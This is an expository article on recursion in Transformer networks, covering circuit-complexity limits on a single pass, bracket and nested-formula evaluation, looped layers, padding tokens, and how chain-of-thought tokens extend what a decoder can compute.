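# Recursion in Transformers: what step-by-step output adds to a single pass, and how depth limits affect tests of generalisation

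## Recursion, nested phrases and the two ways a Transformer produces an answer

A Transformer is a neural network that computes an output from a sequence of symbols. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translating between languages, and essentially all large language models now use some version of it. Recursion is the nesting of a structure inside another of the same kind, as when the noun phrase "the lid of the jar" contains the noun phrase "the jar". English grammar, arithmetic and logic set no limit on such nesting. A Transformer is limited in a sense, because it has a fixed number of layers and its input goes through each of them once. It may partly get round that limit by writing its output a piece at a time and taking each piece back in as input. Researchers disagree about how much this adds and for which kinds of nesting, and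 about what a test on nested sentences can establish.

### The parts of a Transformer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). The next operation, attention, does not itself take word order into account, so it would treat each word in "dog bites man" exactly as it does in "man bites dog". Designers therefore add a second vector to each token's vector. This position encoding depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, partly because they hoped the model would then handle sequences longer than any in its training.

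The vectors pass up through a stack of layers, six in the original Transformer. Each layer has an attention step, in which positions exchange information, and a feed-forward step, in which a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is the weighted average of all the values. In "the cat that slept purred", for example, most of the weight at the position of "purred" might go to "cat".

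A Transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, which makes the design quick to train but also limits how many successive steps it can take. A recurrent network, the older design, processes a text word by word, so it takes more successive steps for a longer text. In one pass through its stack, a Transformer takes a number of successive steps that depends on its number of layers and is the same for five words as for five thousand.

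### Where output goes back in

Transformers come in three arrangements, which differ in what happens to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally defines two of them, the encoder and the decoder. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other. The encoder works in a single pass, meaning that the input runs once through a fixed stack of layers and no output goes back in. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the brackets in a string balance, the network turns one of the final vectors (usually the last) into a probability, and a half or more counts as yes.

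In a decoder, a mask blocks attention to later positions, and the output is a token. The program that runs the model appends this token to the text and runs the stack again on the longer text. Write F(w) for the token that the decoder produces from a text w, and a dot for joining two strings. Then the text after i rounds is

Fⁱ(w) = Fⁱ⁻¹(w) · F(Fⁱ⁻¹(w)), starting from F⁰(w) = w.

This is the decoder loop, also known as autoregressive generation. Each round is a single pass, so the loop can help only when the decoder writes other tokens before its answer or when the answer is more than one token long. Intermediate tokens, also called "chain of thought" or "scratchpad", are tokens that a model writes on the way to its answer but that are not part of it. A model that translates a sentence into a long formula uses the loop even if it writes no intermediate tokens.

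The original Transformer was an encoder-decoder, which combines a single pass with step-by-step output. Its encoder processes the source sentence once, without a mask. Its decoder then writes the translation token by token, and each decoder layer has an extra attention step that takes its keys and values from the encoder's final vectors. Each new token is fed back into the bottom of the decoder's stack, while the encoder's vectors stay the same.

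After each step, a Transformer passes only the chosen token, one from a finite list, from the top layer back to the first. It does not pass back the hundreds or thousands of numbers used to choose that token. Later positions can still attend to vectors computed inside the stack at earlier positions, but a vector that leaves layer four can feed only layer five and those above.

### Rules that contain themselves

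A definition is recursive, in the usage of Stabler (2011), in *Recursion in grammar and performance*, if it uses the thing that it defines. The natural numbers are the standard example: zero is a number, and the successor of any number is a number. A grammar can have the same form:

noun phrase → the + noun

noun phrase → the + noun + in + noun phrase

The lower rule has "noun phrase" on both sides of the arrow, so the two rules together generate "the ball", "the ball in the bottle", "the ball in the bottle in the box" and so on without end. Recursion depth is the number of times a rule or operation nests inside itself in one expression. If "the ball" has depth zero, "the ball in the bottle in the box" has depth two. Some authors start counting at one, so comparing depths across works requires checking where each count starts.

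Recursion is repetition in which each step works on the result of the previous one. Parker (2006), in *Evolving the Narrow Language Faculty*, illustrates this with two baking tasks. Stirring a mix until it is smooth only repeats an action, because no stir relies on the one before. Cutting a cake into sixteen by repeatedly halving the pieces is recursive, because each round of cuts divides the pieces made in the round before.

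In **tail recursion**, the nested phrase comes at the end, as in "the ball in the bottle in the box". A left-to-right reader has to remember only the latest noun. "In the bottle" attaches to the ball, which then needs no further attention, and "in the box" attaches to the bottle. The phrase can therefore be read as a chain of separate facts. Parker also counts nesting at the start of a phrase as tail recursion, as in "John's brother's teacher's book". This requires just as little memory, because the reader replaces John with the brother and then the brother with the teacher.

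Because the links are so local, such phrases may not need recursion at all. McClelland and Kawamoto (1986), defending neural networks, suggested that a parser might manage by recording each phrase with its immediate surroundings. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that easy sentences often contain a non-local link. In "Where did the man who owns the cat say he would move to?", the first word belongs with the last, and the part about the cat can grow to any length without making the question much harder.

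**Centre embedding** puts the nested part in the middle of the outer part. In "the rat the cat chased ran", the reader must remember "the rat" while matching "chased" to "the cat", and then match "ran" to "the rat". Parker's example, "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran", adds another level. The reader must now remember three subjects and match them to the verbs in reverse order: dog, cat, mouse. This takes a last-in, first-out store, which computer scientists call a stack, and the stack has to grow with the depth of nesting.

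The contrast rests on a theorem that Chomsky, and independently Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir, proved around 1960. Langendoen (1975) restates it in *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules*. For any language defined by rules of the above kind, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise its sentences if, and only if, at least one grammar of that kind for the language has no centre embedding.

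Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, add two qualifications that matter for tests. First, a reader who settles no phrase until all its parts are complete has to store every open phrase, even in a tail-recursive sentence, and so loses the advantage of tail recursion. Second, checking a string can take less memory than recovering its structure. Their example is a grammar with the rules S → aS, S → Sb and S → c, which generates any number of a's, then one c, then any number of b's. A machine with very little memory can check that a string has this shape, but no machine with fixed memory can recover, for every such string, the nesting that the rules assign to it. A system could therefore pass a yes-or-no test on these strings and fail a test that requires their structure.

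**Branching recursion** occurs when an operation has two or more inputs, each of which may be a nested expression. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, uses formulas of true (1) and false (0), such as (1 and (not 0)) or 0. In this formula, "not 0" gives 1, then "1 and 1" gives 1, and "1 or 0" gives 1. An operation with one input, like "not", can build only chains, whereas "and" and "or" can build trees. Evaluating a tree requires remembering finished results. Someone working from the left through (1 and 0) or (1 and 1) gets 0 for the first bracket and must remember that 0 and the pending "or" while working out the second. In a deeper tree, each level may add one such result to remember. Trees also grow much faster than chains. Ten levels of "the ball in the bottle" need eleven nouns, but a formula that splits in two at each of ten levels contains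 1,024 ones and zeros.

The depth of an expression does not determine how many steps it takes to process. Stabler describes a short proof in logic that applies one rule of inference three times. If a rule that does all three steps at once is added, the same conclusion follows in a single step. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, flatten nested calculations in a similar way, which typically makes the program larger. Depth is a property of the grammar used to describe a sentence, so a model that gets a sentence of depth five right has not necessarily gone through five nested steps.

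### New combinations and greater depth

A sentence can be new to a model without being any deeper than the sentences in its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their case against the neural networks of the 1980s on this kind of novelty. They used the term systematicity to mean that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book might, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Productivity, by contrast, is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of expressions by finite means, which requires ever longer or deeper expressions.

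Productivity is the harder of the two to argue from, because nobody utters more than a finite number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland, leading advocates of neural networks at the time, denied that unlimited recursion was essential to human thought, and pointed to how badly people cope with centre-embedded sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this difficulty comes from limits on memory and attention. People often do better with more time, or with pencil and paper, without learning any new grammar. Miller and Chomsky had made the same distinction with two imaginary calculators. One stores the rules of arithmetic but has little working space, and the other is built to do only the sums that fit in that space. They behave identically, but only the calculator with the rules improves when given more space. For a Transformer, intermediate tokens are the obvious counterpart of pencil and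 paper, although the model also has to learn what to write.

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) turned both properties into tests for trained networks. For systematicity, they test pairs of elements that never occur together in training, although the rest of the data makes the pairs plausible. For productivity, they train on shorter sequences and test on longer ones. Their artificial language consists of instructions for editing strings of letters, such as "repeat A B C", and one instruction can take the result of another as its input.

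Their productivity test sorts by length, and "repeat A B C D E" is longer than "repeat A B C" without being deeper. Length generalisation (being correct on inputs or outputs longer than any in training) therefore differs from depth generalisation (being correct at greater recursion depths than any in training), even though a deeper sentence is nearly always longer. "Productivity" is also used more loosely for the handling of new sentences in general. Baroni (2019) notes in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that a network can be productive in this looser sense without having systematic rules.

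### What is computable, what training finds and what a test shows

A claim that Transformers can or cannot handle recursion may mean several things. It may be about whether any setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would give the right answers. This can be proved by writing down weights that work or disproved by showing that none could. The claim may instead be about whether training on examples finds such weights, or it may only describe how one trained model did on a finite list of test items.

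A proof that good weights exist is weak evidence that training will find them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what a single pass can do against the behaviour of actual models, and found that predictions of difficulty were much more accurate than predictions of ease. Predictions of ease tend to rest on constructions made by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) likewise describes much of the theory as largely detached from learning. For example, functions applied one after another are surprisingly easy to express in a Transformer, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), yet many experiments have found them hard to learn by gradient methods, which adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error.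 The same paper cautions that proofs of this difficulty typically concern the hardest function in a class, and don't establish how hard it is to learn a particular function of interest.

A Transformer may fail at a task as theory predicts, but for a different reason than the theory gives. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. According to several of the theories, a Transformer cannot solve it in a single pass, and trained Transformers do fail at it. But Altabaa and colleagues found that the models could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that the obstacle lies in the training process rather than in the limits those theories describe.

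Wei argues that no score on a finite benchmark can be evidence that a model has learned a rule, because some lookup table would get every expression in it right. Such a table does exist, but the conclusion seems too strong, because a model trained only to depth two could not have stored the answers for depth ten. Success at depth ten is therefore some evidence of a rule, though it cannot exclude a substitute that fails at depth fifteen. Failure is not decisive either. Hupkes and colleagues note that, for networks trained on natural text, a bad result shows that one particular trained model missed the structure in one particular case, and leaves open what the same architecture might do after different training.

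## What a single pass can compute, and how far more layers help

To prove that no setting of a Transformer's weights gives the right answers, theorists compare Transformers with Boolean circuits, because both work in stages and carry out many operations in parallel at each stage. This comparison gives a limit on nested formulas, though the limit depends on an unproved assumption. It also shows that a single pass can handle some kinds of unlimited nesting.

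### Circuits of constant and of logarithmic depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single bit. Each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures time, because gates at the same level can all compute at once, but only after the level below has finished. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem for all inputs requires a family of circuits, one for each length n.

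TC0 is the class of problems that circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The depth is the same for every input length n, while the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of n. Gates may have any number of inputs, and the circuits may include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let the circuits count, and many other operations can be built from counting. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists adding n numbers, multiplying n numbers and dividing one number by another among the operations these circuits can perform.

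NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. Even the AND of 1,024 bits takes ten levels of these gates, since each level can at best halve the number of values. NC1 contains TC0, because two-input gates can compute a majority in a number of levels proportional to log n. Theorists generally believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, which would mean that some problems need a depth that grows with the input, however slowly.

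### The argument from nested formulas

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision stays within TC0 in a single pass. Logarithmic precision means that the network stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. That is enough to write down any position in the input, but too little to pack a long input into one vector. The proof turns the network into a circuit layer by layer. Attention scores, weighted averages and feed-forward steps all consist of arithmetic on short numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth. The limit thus comes from the parallelism that makes Transformers quick to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally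 parallel design would have a similar limit.

Chiang showed that the result still holds if the number of bits grows as any fixed power of n, rather than as log n. It also holds without rounding for average-hard attention, a simplified form in which each position divides its attention equally among the best-scoring positions. Actual models use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, which makes them weaker in theory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that constant precision limits a single pass to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates.

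Evaluating nested formulas of true and false appears to need more than TC0. According to Chiang, Buss proved in 1987 that this problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a very simple procedure can translate any other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could evaluate all formulas, they could also solve every problem in NC1 by translating it first, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, every Transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision gets some formulas wrong in a single pass.

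As of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that month that TC0 might, for all anyone could prove, contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NC1 lies between TC0 and the class of those problems, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have ruled this out.

A different conjecture leads to a similar limit. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares layers of a Transformer with rounds of communication among many computers, each holding a small part of the data. All known methods seem to need about log n rounds to decide whether a sparse network of n points is connected. If no method can do better, as conjectured, a constant number of layers is too few for that task.

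Wei extends the formula argument to English with a small grammar. A sentence can be "true", "false", "both S and S", "either S or S" or "it is not the case that S", where each S is again a sentence. Deciding whether such a sentence is true is as hard as evaluating a formula, and Wei concludes that the same holds for any language with nested "and", "or" and "not". Computing the truth value is the hard part. Wei turns a formula into a sentence just by swapping symbols for words, which constant-depth circuits can do easily. A test that asks for the formula behind a sentence, rather than its truth value, may therefore leave out the step that the proof shows to be hard.

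### Brackets, and nesting up to a fixed depth

A single pass can still handle much recursion. Chiang points out that checking whether a formula is well formed, as opposed to true, amounts to checking its brackets, which a Transformer can do in a single pass. With one type of bracket, a string is balanced if, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, and the totals are equal at the end. A layer can compute the counts needed for both conditions at every position at the same time. With several types of bracket, each closing bracket must also be of the same type as its partner, so "([)]" fails. Counts also identify the partner, which is the latest opening bracket at the same depth. A single pass can therefore use counts where a left-to-right procedure needs a stack. No known count of this kind gives the truth value of a nested formula.

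In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed two networks for brackets of several types that nest no deeper than a fixed limit D. One has D + 1 layers and uses hard attention, in which a position takes its value from the single highest-scoring position instead of a weighted average. In every layer, each bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side. If the nearest one to the right of an opening bracket is a closing bracket, the network marks the two as matched when their types agree and marks an error when they differ.

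In "([])", the first layer matches the square brackets and removes them. The round brackets are then neighbours, so the second layer can match them. Each layer removes the innermost level of nesting, so D layers remove D levels, and a final layer checks for errors and unmatched brackets. Yao and colleagues cite corpus studies in which natural sentences rarely have more than three levels of centre embedding. Four layers would be enough for the matching in those sentences.

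Their other network needs only two layers, whatever the value of D. Its task is to determine, after each bracket, which brackets may come next. The first layer attends equally to all earlier positions, with the value +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. At position i this gives d/i, where d is the current depth. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, helps to remove the unwanted division by i. It leaves a direction in the plane, at the angle arctan(d/(D + 2 − d)), which differs for every depth. Write **d**ᵢ for this direction as a vector of length one. In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

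20D² (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The product **d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ equals 1 if the depths are the same and is less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ, so a difference in depth costs more than two points. Being a closing bracket costs exactly two. The term j/n, which is never more than one, breaks ties in favour of the latest position. The winner is therefore the latest opening bracket at the current depth, and its type determines which closing bracket may follow. After "([]", for instance, the depth is one and the winner is "(", so the next symbol may be ")" or a new opening bracket.

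The two-layer design also works without a limit on nesting depth if it has some additions, such as being given the length of the input, but Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find that version. They link their design to an earlier study by Ebrahimi and colleagues of two-layer Transformers trained on brackets. In those networks, the second layer often attended to the latest open bracket, as it does in the design, but did so less regularly as the nesting got deeper.

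Yao and colleagues also trained networks on strings of up to 700 brackets and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Both sets used eight types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. All networks with at least two layers were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, only those that encoded position as a single number, proportional to the place in the string, stayed nearly perfect. Networks that used the original Transformer's sine and cosine waves failed. Because the depth limit never changed, the experiment shows generalisation to longer strings but does not test generalisation to deeper nesting.

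### Chains that are as hard as trees

A task can be hard for a single pass even if it needs only fixed memory. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges them in a given way. Each shuffle applies to the result of the one before, so a machine needs to remember only the current order. There are just 120 possible orders, so fixed memory is enough, yet the problem is NC1-complete. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 proof by Barrington and Thérien that recognising regular languages, which are the languages a machine with fixed memory can recognise, is NC1-complete in general.

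Not all chains are hard. For example, evaluating a string of "not"s in front of "true" only requires computing parity, which is in TC0. According to Chiang, every regular language is either NC1-complete or in a smaller class that average-hard attention can handle with suitable position encodings.

This qualifies Wei's account, which attributes the hardness to operations with two or more inputs. Branching recursion with "and", "or" and "not" is hard, but operations with one input can be just as hard if they are rich enough. Brackets are easy despite their centre embedding, so the amount of memory a sequential reader needs is a poor guide to what a parallel network can do.

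### Limits that need no unproved assumption

Two results do not rely on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, but they cover fewer models or fewer inputs. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a Transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers can recognise neither parity nor brackets of unlimited depth. The proof works layer by layer, fixing a small share of the input symbols so that they attract all the attention. Each head takes its value from only one position, so a few symbols with high scores can make it ignore almost all the others. For any fraction C below one, this method can leave at least Cn of the n input symbols free while the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n.

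For parity, changing one of the ignored bits changes the right answer but not the output, so the network must be wrong on one of the two strings. For brackets, Hahn first fixes a block of opening brackets at the start and a block of closing brackets at the end. Whether the string is balanced then depends on the middle, and the network ignores nearly all of it.

Parity and brackets are both in TC0, so the model in Hahn's theorem is weaker than the one in the formula argument. The theorem is compatible with the D + 1 layers of Yao and colleagues because their hard-attention network gets deeper as the nesting limit D rises. Real models use soft attention, although Hahn notes that trained heads often concentrate on one or a few positions. Hahn's results for soft attention assume that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Yao and colleagues avoid this condition by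 using layer normalisation, which can magnify a tiny difference by a factor that grows with n.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit for decoders with several layers and ordinary attention. Their task is a chain of lookups. Finding "John's brother's teacher's landlord" takes three lookups, first for John's brother, then for the brother's teacher, and then for the teacher's landlord. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, from landlords to brothers, followed by the question. Because of the decoder's mask, the positions that hold the landlords cannot use the later tables. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot do L lookups of this kind unless its width grows like a power of the prompt length n. With L + 1 layers, a far smaller network is enough, and so is a single layer that writes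 L intermediate tokens.

The bound applies only to enormously long prompts. It requires H·d·p to be at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), where n is the prompt length in tokens, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, d the size of each head and p the number of bits per number. For two layers, this limit is the 256th root of n, so even with a small H·d·p of 1,000, the theorem covers a two-layer decoder only when the prompt has at least 10^768 tokens. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it cannot explain why any existing model fails at a chain of lookups.

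The limit also depends on the mask. An encoder has no mask and needs only about log L layers for the same task. Chen and colleagues show that proving comparable limits for encoders would require a breakthrough on long-standing problems about circuits. For unmasked networks with soft attention, conditional results may be the best available for some time.

### Letting the number of layers grow

All these limits assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) asked what happens if the number of layers grows as slowly as log n, where n is the input length. They studied looped Transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Because every round uses the same weights, one trained model can run for more rounds on a longer input.

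For the cups, it is enough for the number of layers to grow logarithmically with the number of shuffles. Two neighbouring shuffles combine into one, so a first round can combine all pairs at once and turn 1,024 shuffles into 512. A second round leaves 256, and after ten rounds a single shuffle remains. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that Transformers can carry out this scheme for every regular language. For an input of length n, a looped model needs a block of eight layers, repeated about log₂ n times, and nine further layers. If the rounds don't have to share weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up.

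By the same formula, a Transformer with 32 layers can handle every regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so on strings of up to about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal omit the rounding and give 107 and 440,000.) A task can therefore be impossible at unlimited length but possible at every length anyone is likely to test.

Training comes close to this prediction. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary Transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles of five objects. For each size of network, they recorded the longest stretch over which the best training run was at least 95% accurate. The fitted line was

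layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

so handling twice the length took about five more layers. Width helped far less. In networks with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven tokens to the length that they could handle. This is unusually good evidence that training finds what theory allows. It concerns lengths that the training data covered, however, and does not show that a network trained on short sequences would go on to handle long ones.

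Merrill and Sabharwal left open how many layers nested formulas need, and Jerad and colleagues gave an answer. They write formulas in postfix notation, which puts each operator after its inputs, so that "(1 and 0) or 1" becomes "1 0 and 1 or". The first few layers locate each operator's two inputs. In each round, the looped block then computes the value of every operator whose inputs already have values, so a balanced formula with 1,024 constants takes ten rounds.

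A long, lopsided formula that continues the pattern (((1 and 0) or 1) and 1) would take hundreds of rounds in this way, because each operator needs the result of the one before. Jerad and colleagues avoid this with a method that Rytter devised in 1985. An operator with one known input is a simple function of the other input. For example, "and" with a known 1 returns the other value, while "and" with a known 0 always returns 0. Two such functions in a row combine into one, just as two shuffles do, so each round halves the remaining depth. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length, however deep the nesting.

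A formula with at most D levels of nesting can be evaluated in D rounds, whatever its length, even without Rytter's shortcut. A single pass can therefore evaluate it with a number of layers that can depend on D but does not have to grow with the input. If a large model fails on short formulas of moderate depth, the cause is probably something other than the difference between TC0 and NC1.

### Blank tokens and general grammars

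Appending blank symbols, called padding tokens, to the input also gives a Transformer more room to compute, because each one adds a position where the network can store and combine vectors. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that average-hard-attention Transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. To check a statement about k positions in an input of length n, the network assigns one padding token to each possible choice of k positions, which takes nᵏ tokens, and examines all the choices at once. If the layers are also repeated a number of times proportional to log n, the class becomes TC1, which is defined by circuits with majority gates and logarithmic depth and contains all of NC1. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and repeated layers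 as the source of sequential depth.

Jerad and colleagues used both to recognise context-free languages, which are the languages generated by rules like those for "the ball in the bottle". A parser has to establish facts such as "words three to seven form a noun phrase", and each fact needs a place to be stored. Combining facts from the bottom up could take as many rounds as the parse tree has levels. To save rounds, the algorithm cuts the tree at a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size, and works on all the pieces in parallel. One piece is then a phrase with a gap, such as a sentence missing a noun phrase. A string of N symbols has about N⁴ possible phrases with gaps and about N² ways to cut each, so the algorithm needs about N⁶ padding tokens.

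| Kind of grammar | Rounds of the loop | Padding tokens | Padding for 20 words, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log N | N⁶ | 64,000,000 |
| Unambiguous (at most one tree per string) | log² N | N³ | 8,000 |
| Unambiguous and without branching | log N | N² | 400 |

These figures are for models that combine masked and unmasked attention. A model with only masked attention needs one more factor of N. The bottom row includes simple centre embedding, as in strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. English belongs in the top row, because even "the ball in the bottle in the box" has two parse trees, depending on whether the ball or the bottle is in the box. The figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need less.

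Trained networks showed only part of this advantage. Jerad and colleagues trained networks to classify strings and reported the best of five runs. The largest gain was on formulas in postfix notation, the task where theory predicts one. Accuracy there rose from 67% with a fixed number of layers to 75% with a loop. On formulas in ordinary notation, the fixed network reached 80%, and adding only a loop did not improve accuracy. On strings with two types of bracket, which a fixed number of layers can handle in principle, the fixed network reached only 83%. In most of these tasks, learning seems to have limited accuracy more than expressive power did.

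### Output feedback or sequential steps

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a single pass cannot evaluate formulas of every depth because its number of sequential steps is fixed. Feeding output back as input is one of several ways to add steps. A looped Transformer adds them by passing only vectors from the end of the block back to its beginning, and it can evaluate formulas of every depth without writing any intermediate tokens. Padding adds tokens but no steps, and the model remains within TC0. A decoder that writes only about log n intermediate tokens also stays within TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out in their work on logarithmic depth.

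The number of extra steps a computation needs depends on whether the model loops its layers or writes tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a computation as a diagram of operations, each of which can run only once its inputs are ready. A looped model can do all the operations at one level together, so the number of rounds it needs is proportional to the depth of the diagram. A model that writes tokens can do the operations one at a time, so the number of tokens is proportional to the total number of operations. A formula that splits in two at each of ten levels would take about ten rounds or about a thousand tokens. However, Xu and Sato's looped network has to be wide enough to hold many results at once, and they allow a different network for each input length.

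Loops are also limited. Suppose the prompt contains a grammar and a string, and the task is to decide whether the grammar generates the string. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, even a number of rounds that grows like a power of log n is too small, unless every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time also has a fast parallel solution. Decoders that write polynomially many intermediate tokens do not have this limitation. Kolaitis and Sengupta observe that most current language models rely on such tokens. A decoder with a fixed stack of layers has no other way to take more steps.

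## What is gained when each output is fed back as input

A decoder gets extra steps only by writing tokens, so theorists measure its computation by the number of tokens it writes. Let t(n) be that number for an input of length n, with each step adding one token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) say that a decoder solves a yes-or-no problem in t(n) steps if, for every input, the last token it writes is the right answer. The number of steps may grow with n, but the network stays the same.

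### One formula, one operation at a time

The formula (1 and (not 0)) or 0 contains three operations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a decoder can evaluate such a formula, or any other Boolean circuit, by writing the value of one gate per token. Call the inputs, from left to right, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. The decoder then writes three more values:

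| Token | Operation | Values that attention must fetch | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | not x₂ | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| x₅ | x₁ and x₄ | x₁ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| x₆ | x₅ or x₃ | x₅ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 1 |

Attention fetches at most two values per round, and the feed-forward step combines them. The position encodings describe the circuit. For example, the encoding of position 3 represents the instruction "next, apply 'not' to the value at position 2". Simulating a circuit with T gates takes T tokens, however deep the circuit is.

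The value x₄ leaves the top layer in one round and enters the bottom layer in the next. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting its depth to zero. A single pass would need about a thousand layers to do a thousand nested operations one after another, but with the loop, the same few layers do them all.

In this construction only the ones and zeros are input, and the operators are part of the network. If the whole formula is input, the decoder must also work out which operation comes next. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, have the decoder rewrite the formula after each operation, as a pupil might:

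(1 and (not 0)) or 0 = (1 and 1) or 0 = 1 or 0 = 1

Most of this is copying. For the first three tokens after the first equals sign, attention must find the tokens at the same positions in the original formula. At the fourth position, the decoder must detect that "(not 0)" contains nothing left to simplify and write 1 in place of those four tokens. After that, each token to be copied is three positions further along in the old line than in the new one, so the fifth token of the new line is the eighth token of the old.

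Feng and colleagues proved that a decoder with five layers, five heads per layer and a width that does not depend on the length of the formula can do all this for arithmetic modulo a prime number, which has a finite set of possible values. They also showed that the conditional limit on a single pass for true/false formulas applies to this arithmetic. A recurrent network of constant size cannot use the same format, because its fixed memory cannot hold a line of any length. The decoder does not need to store the old line because it can attend to it.

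The rewriting format uses many more tokens than a list of values. A fully bracketed formula with m two-input operations has 4m + 1 tokens, and evaluating each operation shortens it by four. The rewritten lines therefore contain 2m² − m tokens in total, not counting equals signs. This comes to 190 tokens for ten operations and 19,900 for a hundred, compared with 10 and 100 for a list of values.

Worked steps may improve a trained model because they contain more information about the task, rather than because the model reads them back. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by training models to track five objects through a series of shuffles. Some models learned to write the order after each shuffle and then read it back. Others were trained to predict the same orders, each at the position of the corresponding shuffle, but never received them as input. Only the models with feedback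 did the task well. Without feedback, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing one of five numbers. On addition modulo seven, which is in TC0, the extra training targets were enough at moderate lengths even without feedback. The theory predicts this difference between the two tasks.

### How much each number of steps adds

Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey collects results for different numbers of steps. Each result assumes a particular kind of attention and precision. The main results come from Li and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025).

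| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the decoder can solve | Attention | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax | About log n |
| About n | All regular languages, and more | Average-hard | About log n |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Average-hard | About log n |
| Unlimited | Everything that a computer can solve | Softmax | About the logarithm of the text's final length |

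A decoder that writes log n tokens stays within TC0 because a circuit can try every possible continuation. With two possible tokens, ten rounds can produce only 1,024 continuations, which is no more than the number of symbols in an input of length 1,024. The circuit can therefore contain a copy of the network for each continuation. It checks in parallel whether each token is the one the network would have produced at that point, and takes the answer from the only continuation that passes. These checks add only a constant number of levels. If each number has a constant number of bits, the same argument keeps the decoder within AC0.

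For regular languages, n + 1 tokens are enough. With the five cups, the decoder writes the order after the first shuffle, then the order after the second, and so on. In each round it uses the latest order, which is the last token written, and one shuffle, which is n places further back. Its final token indicates whether the string belongs to the language.

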